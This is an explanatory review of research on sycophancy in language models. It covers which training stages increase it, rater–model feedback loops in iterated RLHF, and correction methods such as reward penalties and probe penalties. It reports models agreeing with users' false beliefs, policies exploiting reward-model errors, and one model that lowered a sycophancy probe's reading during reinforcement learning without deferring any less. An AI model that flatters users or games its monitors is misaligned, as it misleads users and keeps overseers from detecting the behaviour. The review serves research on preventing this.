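A model can become sycophantic in several ways. It may have learned to agree from the text it first trained on or the example answers it later imitated. The reward model may have predicted raters' choices inaccurately, and optimisation may have exaggerated a small preference for agreement. Researchers cannot tell which of these happened from a finished model's behaviour, so some test open models after each stage of training.

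*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model, trained only to predict text, gave weight to a claim in the prompt when choosing an answer, so human ratings cannot explain this habit. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer because the user objected, but every model with further training sometimes did, so later training probably contributes to this behavior.

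Researchers disagree about which later stage of training increases sycophancy most. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that learning from example answers generally caused the largest increase across three families of models. In one comparison, the open model OLMo 3 became 8.0 points more sycophantic at this stage and 2.2 points more during preference training. Its sycophancy then rose another 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

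By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 more than doubled during preference training and stayed high afterwards. The two papers used different tests, which may explain much of the conflict. A model can become more willing to abandon an answer under pressure while its responses to a user's opinions change less.

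Even the larger rise in sycophancy is not evidence of biased human raters. Part of OLMo 3's preference data used GPT's judgements, and another part treated one model's answers as better than another's. The rise was largest when the researchers trained only on the second part. Although that data seemed neutral, they could predict a trained model's sycophancy from how often the two source models were sycophantic. The trained model apparently picked up a general tendency from the preferred model's answers, without raters rewarding agreement.

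*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched the same preference data for sycophantic examples but could not find the source of the rise. Removing 30,000 pairs that looked most relevant reduced sycophancy only slightly. A rise in sycophancy during preference training is therefore weak evidence of rater bias, unless researchers also show that the raters favoured agreement.

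Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to isolating the judge's role, though their judge was an AI. They trained copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a judge that favoured either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value wrongly agreed with users 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to show the opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end, as theory predicts when training amplifies a small bias.

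The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, sycophancy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The experiment therefore shows that a judge's bias can cause sycophancy, but not that an ordinary judge has such a bias.

The evidence on human judges is piecemeal. Randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and tests by Sharma and colleagues show that a reward model based partly on human choices sometimes favours such answers. Wen and colleagues linked a reward based on human judgements to changes in a model's answers, but the missing stories probably exaggerated the effect. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on human ratings that differ only in the raters' bias, which none of these studies did.

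Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing their hypothesis about stressed raters with an audit that looks for a preference for answers offering immediate and unconditional reassurance. Most of the evidence they cite about stressful work concerns content moderators, not preference raters. If they are right, raters should favour such reassurance more as they see more distressing material, and trained models should be especially reassuring about grief or loneliness but not on neutral subjects. Only companies with records of individual raters can test the first prediction. Outsiders can test the second on public models, but a positive result would not prove the hypothesis, because a company might have made its model reassuring on purpose.

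## When drift feeds on itself: studies of learner and rater changing each other

Most of the experiments so far follow a bias through one round of training, from the raters to the finished model. Developers often run several rounds, in which raters judge the trained model's new behaviour and their judgements train the next version. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how a shift in raters' state can pass into the reward model and then into the answers. This one-way chain becomes a loop only if the new answers change the raters' next judgements or the starting point for the next round.

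Three such loops are easy to confuse. In a *brake*, good performance makes the rater stricter, and the smaller rewards slow learning. In *runaway growth*, a trait that raters favour becomes more common every round because each round builds on the last. In *shifting judgement*, people's judgement changes as they use the system. Because a brake slows change while runaway growth sustains it, evidence for one is little evidence for the other.

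### A standard that only rises

The simulated Atari trainer, which shrank the reward as the learner's best score rose, is an example of a brake. Ramesh and colleagues chose this rule because learners improve unevenly. Several poor games often follow a burst of good ones, and a trainer who has just seen the good games will probably underrate the poor ones. But their rule uses the best score since training began, so the standard stays stricter after the burst ends.

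In the earlier example of a straight-line fall, a learner with a best score of 20 gets 80% of the normal reward. Scoring 60 in one lucky game would cut the reward to 40%, where it would stay however badly the learner played afterwards. A rater who used the average of the last ten games would cut the reward only to 76%, and it would return to 80% after ten more scores of 20. If the learner's scores then fell to 5, this rater would eventually raise the reward to 95%, which might help the learner recover.

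Ramesh and colleagues warn that biased ratings and changing behaviour could destabilise each other, but they studied each separately. People praise a live learner less as it improves, as Cobot's users did, but those observations don't show that the reduced praise slowed learning.

### How a favoured trait compounds

Runaway growth needs no change in the raters. Take again the raters who prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones by 60 to 40, and a developer who trains at an optimisation pressure of 1. One round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If the next round starts from the trained policy, it multiplies them by 1.5 again:

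odds after t rounds = starting odds × 1.5^t

Five rounds raise agreement from 20% to about 66%, the same as a single round at a pressure of 5. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because the starting policy moves too. The formula sets no limit on agreement below 100%.

If the developer instead restarts every round from the original policy and uses the same reward model, agreement reaches 27% in the first round and stays there. New comparisons would not change this, as long as raters still split 60 to 40 and the reward model fits their votes. A larger share of agreeing answers in the data gives the reward model more examples of agreement, but it doesn't widen the score gap.

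A third option is to continue from the last policy but mix its favoured answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The last column of the table shows this option, assuming that half the training examples are reference answers and that 20% of those agree with the user.

| Rounds | Continue from last policy | Restart from original policy | Continue, with half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
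| 1 | 27% | 27% | 24% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | 26% |
| 5 | 66% | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | 94% | 27% | 29% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 27% | 29% |

A small amount of reference data offers much less protection. If it makes up only a tenth of the examples, agreement settles at 77%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the theory behind this calculation. They had in mind image generators whose users pick a favourite from several pictures, with the favourites going into the training data for the next generator. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of this are equivalent to one run of RLHF at a pressure of t. A preferred trait spreads more slowly when users choose from only a few. With two candidates at a time, a 60–40 preference takes a trait from 20% to 39% in five rounds, compared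 with 66% when there are very many candidates. In the end, only outputs with the highest reward remain.

They tested this on a generator of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. In each round it produced 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user selected 2,500, favouring those that a classifier rated most likely to be planes. Within ten rounds the generator produced almost only planes. In another run, the simulated user favoured any picture that the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. The classes still became more and more unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal.

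### Repeated rounds of preference training

Language models show the same difference between continuing and restarting. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave small models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then put them through repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the original. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

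The trait could reliably grow when each round continued from the last model, and in some runs it became extreme, but it mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a large dataset and a learning rate that never fell, and growth stopped after the second round.

The simulated rater in this experiment always preferred the newer model's answer, a far stronger preference than 60 to 40. The experiment shows that the loop can run, but not how fast it would run with real raters. Growth was rare when the researchers trained models only to imitate their predecessors' text, again restarting from the original model each time. A trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 trials when the training text was documents. With chat answers, a trait grew when the researchers had planted it with 24 examples but died out when they used 26.

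In full RLHF, developers can also retrain the reward model on the latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds to study over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model and gets high scores for poor answers. They ran eight repetitions of nearly every method. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Much smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a small language model was trained against them.

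Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable method. The small reward models came to agree better with the large one, and the answers improved, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. In the third and fourth rounds, their average score from the large model did not rise above zero. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover.

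Retraining helped because the stand-in rater was right by definition. When the policy exploited an error in the small reward model, the stand-in rater scored those answers lower in the next set of comparisons. Biased raters would not correct the reward model this way, because if they prefer answers that agree with them, they will favor those answers again in each new set.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about retraining even when the labels are correct. The policy writes the answers that the next reward model learns from, so it influences its own future rewards. They show that the full effect of a change in the policy has two parts:

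full effect = change in the current score + effect of the new answers on the reward model's later scores

Standard training treats the reward model as fixed. The policy can then settle on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In the researchers' small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

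The two papers seem to disagree, possibly because their set-ups differ. Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy each round, so it did not carry over bad habits, and they pooled the data, which kept ordinary answers among the examples. Their larger reward models also did better than their smaller ones, which fits Gauthier and colleagues' point about simplicity. Neither paper studied raters with a consistent bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) add that training can also spread an unwanted trait that raters don't favour. This can happen if the trait tends to accompany the model's better answers, because the model produces the answers that raters compare.

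### People who come to share the system's bias

In all these studies, the raters' preferences stayed fixed. Glickman and Sharot ran experiments with 1,401 participants to examine whether people's own judgements change (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

In the main experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

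A new set of 50 people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials, in which they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers drifted towards the classifier's bias, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answers for the same faces, so they were not simply copying it.

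The drift depended both on the answers people saw and on where they thought the answers came from. People who knowingly saw other people's answers showed no reliable drift. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, the share of "more sad" responses reached 55.3% in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%.

The classifier had exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were noisy as well as biased. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point bias, it labeled every group "more sad". The random labels had no other pattern to learn, so always giving the more common answer predicted them best. A policy trained without a penalty similarly always gives the majority's preferred answer.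 Random noise in ratings can therefore make a small systematic bias more damaging.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a comparable effect. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After people looked at these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. There was no such increase in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

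Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their face experiment ran the feedback loop only once. They did not retrain the classifier on judgements from the people it had influenced, or test how long the influence lasted. The classifier also learned by imitating answers, not by reinforcement learning. The experiment is strong evidence that a biased system can shift people's judgements, but weaker evidence that the bias would keep growing.

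### Teachers who respond to learning that isn't there

A rater's expectations can also change when the learner does not. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies, selected from a list of 195 papers, in which people taught robots. They classified each study by how often the robot actually updated what it knew and how often it would have appeared to the teacher to do so: never, once at the end, at intervals, or continuously.

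In several studies the robot learned nothing during the session, but its scripted movements or gaze suggested that it was following along. Teachers responded by exaggerating their actions, changing their timing and altering their demonstrations. In another study, the robot changed position between demonstrations but did not learn until later. People who taught this robot cared more about giving it varied examples than did people whose robot stayed still.

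These teachers mostly demonstrated tasks instead of rating behaviour, and the review combines small studies with different designs. Dallas and colleagues also inferred what teachers perceived from what the robot showed them. The review still matters for feedback because it suggests that people respond to a learner's apparent progress. They could raise their standards too early for a learner that looks more competent than it is.

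### When the model and its users both move

Runaway growth and shifting judgement could reinforce each other. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extended Ferbach and colleagues' theory to users whose tastes follow what they see:

new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average of the model's new output

Here β is the speed at which people adapt. The researchers prove that, without reference data, any kind of output can take over completely if the model and its users both lean towards it strongly enough at the start.

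In the main experiment, after simulated users who initially wanted only planes had selected pictures for 20 rounds, the share of planes had risen from about 10% to over 95%. Users who initially wanted cats drove the model towards cats. When 90% of the training data came from an evenly balanced reference set, all ten classes stayed near 10% in both cases.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. With β at 0.01, the users kept at least 82% of the weight on their original preference after 20 rounds, and that preference was already as one-sided as possible. The model mainly followed the users, much as in Ferbach and colleagues' test with fixed preferences. A run with a slight initial preference and faster adaptation would be more informative.

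The theory's guarantee is also much narrower than the simulation suggests. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. At the settings they simulated, the guarantee holds only if fewer than one in ten billion training examples come from the model, yet the simulation stayed balanced when one in ten did. They acknowledge that their formula assumes the worst case.

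### How much of each loop researchers have seen in people

| Loop | Observed with real people | Inferred from theory or simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Raters mark middling play down after expert play, and trainers praise a live learner less as it improves | The stricter marks then stall the learner |
| Runaway growth | People prefer agreeable answers, and a model trained partly on users' ratings became more sycophantic | The trait keeps growing over several rounds |
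| Shifting judgement | People adopt a biased system's errors, and teachers respond to apparent learning | The changed judgements make the next system more biased |

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is probably the closest public example of runaway drift, since users' ratings influenced both its training and its release. However, the feedback loop between the model and its users ran at most once.

People and learners have changed each other in live training, but not in a way that made a bias grow. Knox and Stone's trainers, for example, punished circling robots more. To test for a growing bias, researchers could have the same raters judge a model over several rounds of training on their ratings. A second group would see the same answers, but the model would not train on its ratings. If bias grew equally in both groups, exposure to the answers would be enough to explain it. To see the effect on the model,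 researchers could compare it with a copy trained only on the first group's initial judgements.

### What slows drift down

Contrast effects can work against a decline. Suppose a rater's mark equals the quality of a performance plus half the change since the last one. If a learner's quality falls from a steady 4 to 3, its mark falls from 4 to 2.5. This larger drop pushes the learner back toward its earlier behaviour more strongly than accurate marks would. If quality stays at 3, the next mark is 3 and the extra penalty disappears.

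The protection is weaker against gradual change. If the same learner slips from 4 to 3 in ten equal steps, each mark is only 0.05 below the true quality, and a person might not notice the difference. That may be why the contrast effect faded for the late-training player in Ramesh and colleagues' trials. Dallas and colleagues also expect teachers to recognise learning only once the robot's behaviour has visibly changed. Missing small changes would remove something that slows learning as the learner approaches expert level, but it would also let a slow decline go unnoticed.

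Raters can also turn against a trait once there is too much of it. If the 60–40 raters became evenly split once half the answers agreed with the user, and disliked agreement beyond that point, the share of agreeing answers would settle at about 50% instead of climbing to 100%. Extreme traits are often easy to spot. As traits grew in Roe and colleagues' models, sentences became short and repetitive, and one model trained by imitation ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

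People sometimes correct themselves without any such warning. The first 50 people in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first block of trials, but only 51.9% in the rest. Correction is less likely when people don't realise a system has influenced them. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of dots was moving to the right, alongside one algorithm that was always accurate and another that guessed about 25 points too high. The two algorithms influenced participants' estimates equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

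## Trials of corrections: changing the question, the model of the rater or the reward

People seldom correct a bias they haven't noticed, so researchers have looked for ways to correct it from outside. Some change what raters see or how the question is worded. Others keep the ratings but change the learner's assumptions about the rater, or adjust the resulting reward. All these methods need some outside knowledge of what a good judgement looks like, and they miss biases which that knowledge doesn't cover.

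### Changing the question

A person's correct answer can still mislead a learner if the algorithm treats it as the answer to a different question. COACH deals with this by interpreting people's marks as advantages. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm's preference model.

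Their participants compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. People may instead prefer the clip with better decisions, meaning lower *regret*. Regret is the number of points the vehicle loses by departing from the best possible route.

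Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. In one clip it drives three squares the wrong way and picks up a coin, for −2 points. In the other it drives three squares towards the destination, for −3. The first clip has more points, but after it the vehicle can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 13 = 35, compared with −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 after the second. The first clip therefore has a regret of 5 and the second has none. If a person sensibly chooses the second clip, an algorithm that counts only the points within each clip will assign coins a negative value.

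Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one reading or the other. In the table, a better reward means that policies trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible score more often than policies trained on a reward learned from an unsteered group. The researchers judged this from charts, without a statistical test.

| Change | Reading it encouraged | People (steered / unsteered) | Did answers shift? | Better reward? |
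|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each clip | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people on the same task | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people on a different task | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Points | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
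| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not reliably | Yes |

Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the true reward. It worked better than showing the score did in the Atari trials, where the contrast effect remained. Here raters could tell directly from the numbers which of two clips to choose, whereas the Atari workers still had to decide what mark a score deserved.

Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new task with a spaceship. The researchers suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up points. Untrained people also followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

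Rewording the question is the easiest change. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The researchers also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" on a version of the grid with tunnels that led to random places, to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up, even when that was due to luck. Answers did not reliably shift that way, but they did shift towards regret, so rewording can have unintended effects.

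Most of these groups were very small. Their statistical tests compared individual answers, up to 500 from ten people, but answers from the same person are not independent, so the results are less certain than the test statistics suggest. The training that made answers fit the points reading but produced a worse reward is another reason for caution. The researchers attribute this outcome to a weakness of that reading, under which several different rewards can explain the same answers.

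All participants had learned the point values beforehand. These methods clarify which quantity people should judge, but a rater could still overestimate that quantity when a performance looks confident.

### Showing people what an update changed

Raters also need to notice when their feedback has made a learner worse, but people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested a way to counter this assumption in a study of 280 participants. Each participant watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, then corrected its moves. The program then proposed whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections so far. Each participant went through this cycle five times.

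In the group that had to accept every update, 35% of the updates failed to raise the agent's average score over a set of 18 boards. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some watched them on the board where they had just given feedback, others on a random board, and others on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update failed to improve the agent's average score, people who saw the board with the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time. People who saw the feedback board rejected it only 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. The final agents scored 9.77 on average in the largest-difference group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group without a choice.

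The feedback board did help people recognise an improvement on that board (89.8% correct, against 77.7%), and they rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. People's satisfaction with a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to how well it helps them judge.

The program had to calculate both policies' true scores to find the board where they differed most. A developer without a true reward would need another way to choose, such as picking the situations in which the policies act most differently. The participants also had a scoring rule to judge by. A clear demonstration would not help raters who like the harmful change, as users seemed to in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

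### One number for how reliable people are

Instead of changing people's answers, a learner can trust them less. Many reward-learning methods include a *rationality parameter*, written here as κ, in the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (r(A) − r(B))))

At κ = 0, people choose at random. If A is one point better, they choose it 73% of the time at κ = 1 and 95% of the time at κ = 3. Researchers often just set κ to 1.

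Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated κ instead. A simulated person had to cross a grid of coloured squares, and the reward depended on the colours. The researchers first gave this person four known rewards to pursue and recorded five responses for each. They then chose the κ that made these responses most likely and used it to infer an unknown reward from five more responses.

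The simulated people had systematic biases as well as random noise. When the learner was trained on demonstrations of a route, fitting κ helped if the person was short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments. For a person with both biases, a learner with κ fixed at 1 missed 37% of the reward it could have gained over random behaviour. A learner with a fitted κ missed 11%, and one given the exact biases missed 5%. The standard errors are 8 to 12 percentage points, so the 11% and 5% results are hard to tell apart.

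Fitting κ did not help when the person was too optimistic about how moves would turn out. When the person was short-sighted, it helped more with comparisons than with emergency stops, where the person halts the robot partway along its route. The improvement for emergency stops was slight and could be due to chance.

Seven real people then compared options and gave demonstrations using controls that sometimes slipped. Fitting κ improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot used κ to choose which kind of feedback to request.

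Overestimating κ did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks the worse of two options that differ by one point. At κ = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 27%, so that reward remains plausible to the learner. At κ = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so this one error almost rules out the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues measured the benefit for short-sighted people by comparing a fitted noise level with a default one. The learner with the fitted level often still did much worse than one with a correct model of the bias, so the benefit need not contradict the simulations in *Human irrationality*, where treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy led to very poor inferences.

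With plenty of data, no single value of κ can remove a preference that raters share. If raters choose agreeing answers 60% of the time, the fitted reward gap is 0.41/κ. Halving κ doubles the gap, and no positive value reverses it. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only five responses and considered only rewards of the same overall size, so a lower κ mainly kept it from giving too much weight to a few mistakes.

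### Giving suspicious judgements less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each judgement its own κ. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a known bias, and then

κ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the level of suspicion that halves the weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10 (values invented for illustration), a choice with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

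The estimate depends on both the question and the answer a person chose. In a famous puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. They can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A correct answer keeps its full weight, whereas a method that distrusted the whole question would discard it along with the wrong ones.

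The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger such errors. They created the labels themselves instead of using real raters. For each question, three labels marked the biased answer as better and one marked the correct answer as better. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model.

| Questions | Untrained model | Trained with fixed κ | Trained with varying κ |
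|---|---|---|---|
| Large set (2,900 test questions) | 42.4% correct | about 2% | 67.6% |
| Small set (21 test questions) | about 41% | 9–10% | 49.2% |

The fixed values ranged from 0.1 to 1, and all of them failed, as the 0.41/κ calculation would suggest. Varying κ can succeed because the weights no longer cancel out. With three biased labels for every correct one, the reward model favours the correct answer only if

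weight of a correct choice > 3 × weight of a biased choice

With five biased labels for every correct one, the weight has to be more than five times as large. At that ratio, the method scored 53.5% on the large set, compared with 82.7% when the two kinds of label were equally common. The gain over the untrained model on the small set could be due to chance, because that set had only 21 questions. Training on the large set did not measurably change the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

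Success depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias in the large set that it identified more than 85% of the time, the trained model gained over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed κ. For the four types that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. A poor judge made nothing worse, which Horter and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but a model trained with a fixed κ already got almost every answer wrong, so its score had little room to fall. In real data with a milder bias, a judge that treated reliable answers as unreliable could do damage.

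The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types it consistently judged backwards, and then reversing its verdicts on those types. To detect sycophancy, a judge would have to know when the user is wrong. A language model that shares the user's misconception would give the misguided choice full weight.

### Subtracting the contrast effect

If a bias follows a regular pattern, a learner can estimate the pattern and remove it. Nota, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Contrast Effect Exploitation in Recommendations*, did this for an online shop that displays each recommended item beside two similar ones. The other items can make the recommended one look better than it is. Their model is

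chance of a purchase = appeal of the item + effect of the group

The shop can separate an item's appeal from the effect of its group by assuming that this effect depends only on how different the group's items are from each other, and that it follows the same curve for every item. For example, item X might sell to 5% of visitors in a varied group and item Y to 4.5% in a uniform group. If other items sell 2 percentage points better in varied groups, Y would reach 6.5% in X's place, so Y is the more appealing item. The shop has to use some groups that are more varied than others, because otherwise many different curves would fit the sales.

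In a simulated shop based on Amazon reviews, an ordinary learning algorithm became good at making sales but stopped improving at finding the most appealing items, which the corrected algorithm did find. A half-and-half mixture of the two sold about as much as the ordinary algorithm while relying less on the contrast effect. The contrast effect was also simulated, using the shared curve that the method assumes.

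The same idea could apply to people who rate a learner. Each mark would be modelled as the quality of the performance plus a shift that depends on the previous performance. To estimate the shift, researchers would show similar performances after good and bad ones, as Ramesh and colleagues did. But the shift they found faded for a player from late in training, so using one estimate for all players would probably overcorrect the marks of good ones. If raters always add 0.3 for a confident manner, regardless of the previous performance, the method would count the 0.3 as quality.

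### Using only the order of ratings

A rater who is harsh or generous may still put performances in the right order. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* therefore ignores the distances between ratings. It takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If people rated three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is

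((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67

Training adjusts the reward model until it puts the clips in the same order as the ratings do. Squaring every rating would make no difference, because the order would stay the same.

In the test with eight volunteers, each person rated 100 clips per task using between 4 and 12 levels, a number they chose themselves. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores. On both robot tasks, learners trained with this method improved faster and ended with higher scores than learners trained with an earlier method that needs fixed boundaries between levels (p < 0.006).

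The method also allows the levels to change during training. Early on, the scale can have separate levels for several kinds of poor performance, and these can later be merged into one low level as better performances appear. This suits raters whose standards rise. However, this part was tested only with simulated ratings, because the volunteers rated a fixed set of clips rather than an improving learner.

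The mathematical guarantee assumes that every clip at a higher level is better than every clip at a lower one. A contrast effect can break this assumption. If a rater gives a middling clip a 3 after watching a beginner, and a slightly better clip a 2 after watching an expert, the method will learn the wrong order. A bonus for confidence can also reverse the order.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward itself. When a user states a false belief, the corrected reward is

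corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

where agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that keeps training from making agreement more common is

λ = ln(W₁ / W₀) / β, or 0 if this is negative

β is the optimisation pressure, and W₁ and W₀ are the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting answers, as in the covariance theorem. In the 60–40 example at a pressure of 5, W₁ is 7.59 and W₀ is 1, so λ is 2.03 / 5 = 0.41. This is exactly the gap that the raters' bias created. Agreement then stays at 20% instead of rising to 65.5%.

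When scores vary within each group, the penalty can't simply equal the average gap. In the earlier example with a few very high-scoring agreeing answers, correcting answers had the higher average, so a penalty based on averages would be zero. The formula also gives zero at a pressure of 0.5, where agreement falls even without a penalty. At a pressure of 2, where agreement would otherwise rise to 97%, the formula gives a penalty of 1.70.

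The researchers prove that this policy stays closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from raters. But it only prevents agreement from increasing, so if the starting model endorses false beliefs 20% of the time, the corrected model may too.

A separate λ for every prompt would take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. That version holds agreement steady only on average, so agreement can still grow on the prompts where raters favoured it most. Both versions need a program that detects agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. If the penalty applied to every prompt, it would also penalise agreement with users who are right.

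Shapira and colleagues have proved these results but have not trained a model with the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran the closest test, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to find signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and subtracted the probe's output from the reward. This made several open-source language models less sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the test used best-of-N selection, not full training.

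Full training gives a model more opportunity to evade the detector. *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford student report by Carneiro, describes a small experiment that added a similar probe to the reward during reinforcement learning. The probe's reading fell more than one standard deviation below its original level, but an AI judge found no significant change in how much the model deferred to users. The experiment covered only one model and one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues expect the same difficulty, particularly when an answer supports a belief through selective framing instead of saying that it is true.

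### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the bias

All of these corrections require someone to decide which part of a judgement is error. In the example of the 60–40 preference for agreement, where the score gap is 0.41, the raters may value agreement 0.41 points more than correction and judge without error. They may value both equally and lean towards agreement by mistake. Or they may value correction 1 point more and err by 1.41 points towards agreement. All three explanations predict a 60–40 split in every future vote, but the model should agree more if the first is true and less if the third is.

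Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions. In the most extreme case, a person who pursues a goal perfectly acts the same as someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong.

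Mindermann and Armstrong show that a reasonable preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem, even though the second explanation seems absurdly complicated. Such a preference can't rule out combinations that would lead to very bad results for the person. One difficulty is that "people want whatever they choose" is simpler than a true account that lists all their biases.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, draws a comparison with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can favour one theory over the other, but either will do for making predictions. The choice does matter with preferences, because a learner acts on the reward it infers and may behave in ways that nobody has shown it.

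Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs simple "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. The usual reply is that these assumptions can be modest, and that a few trusted answers can replace many of them. For instance, a developer could collect 400 votes on questions with known answers, each between a correct answer and an equally well-written one that endorses the user's mistake. If raters choose the mistake 60% of the time, the sampling error is only about 2.5 percentage points, so the bias is clear. If the developer decides that the correct answer should score 1 point higher, the raters' error is 1.41 points, which the developer can subtract from the scores of answers that agree with the user on other questions.

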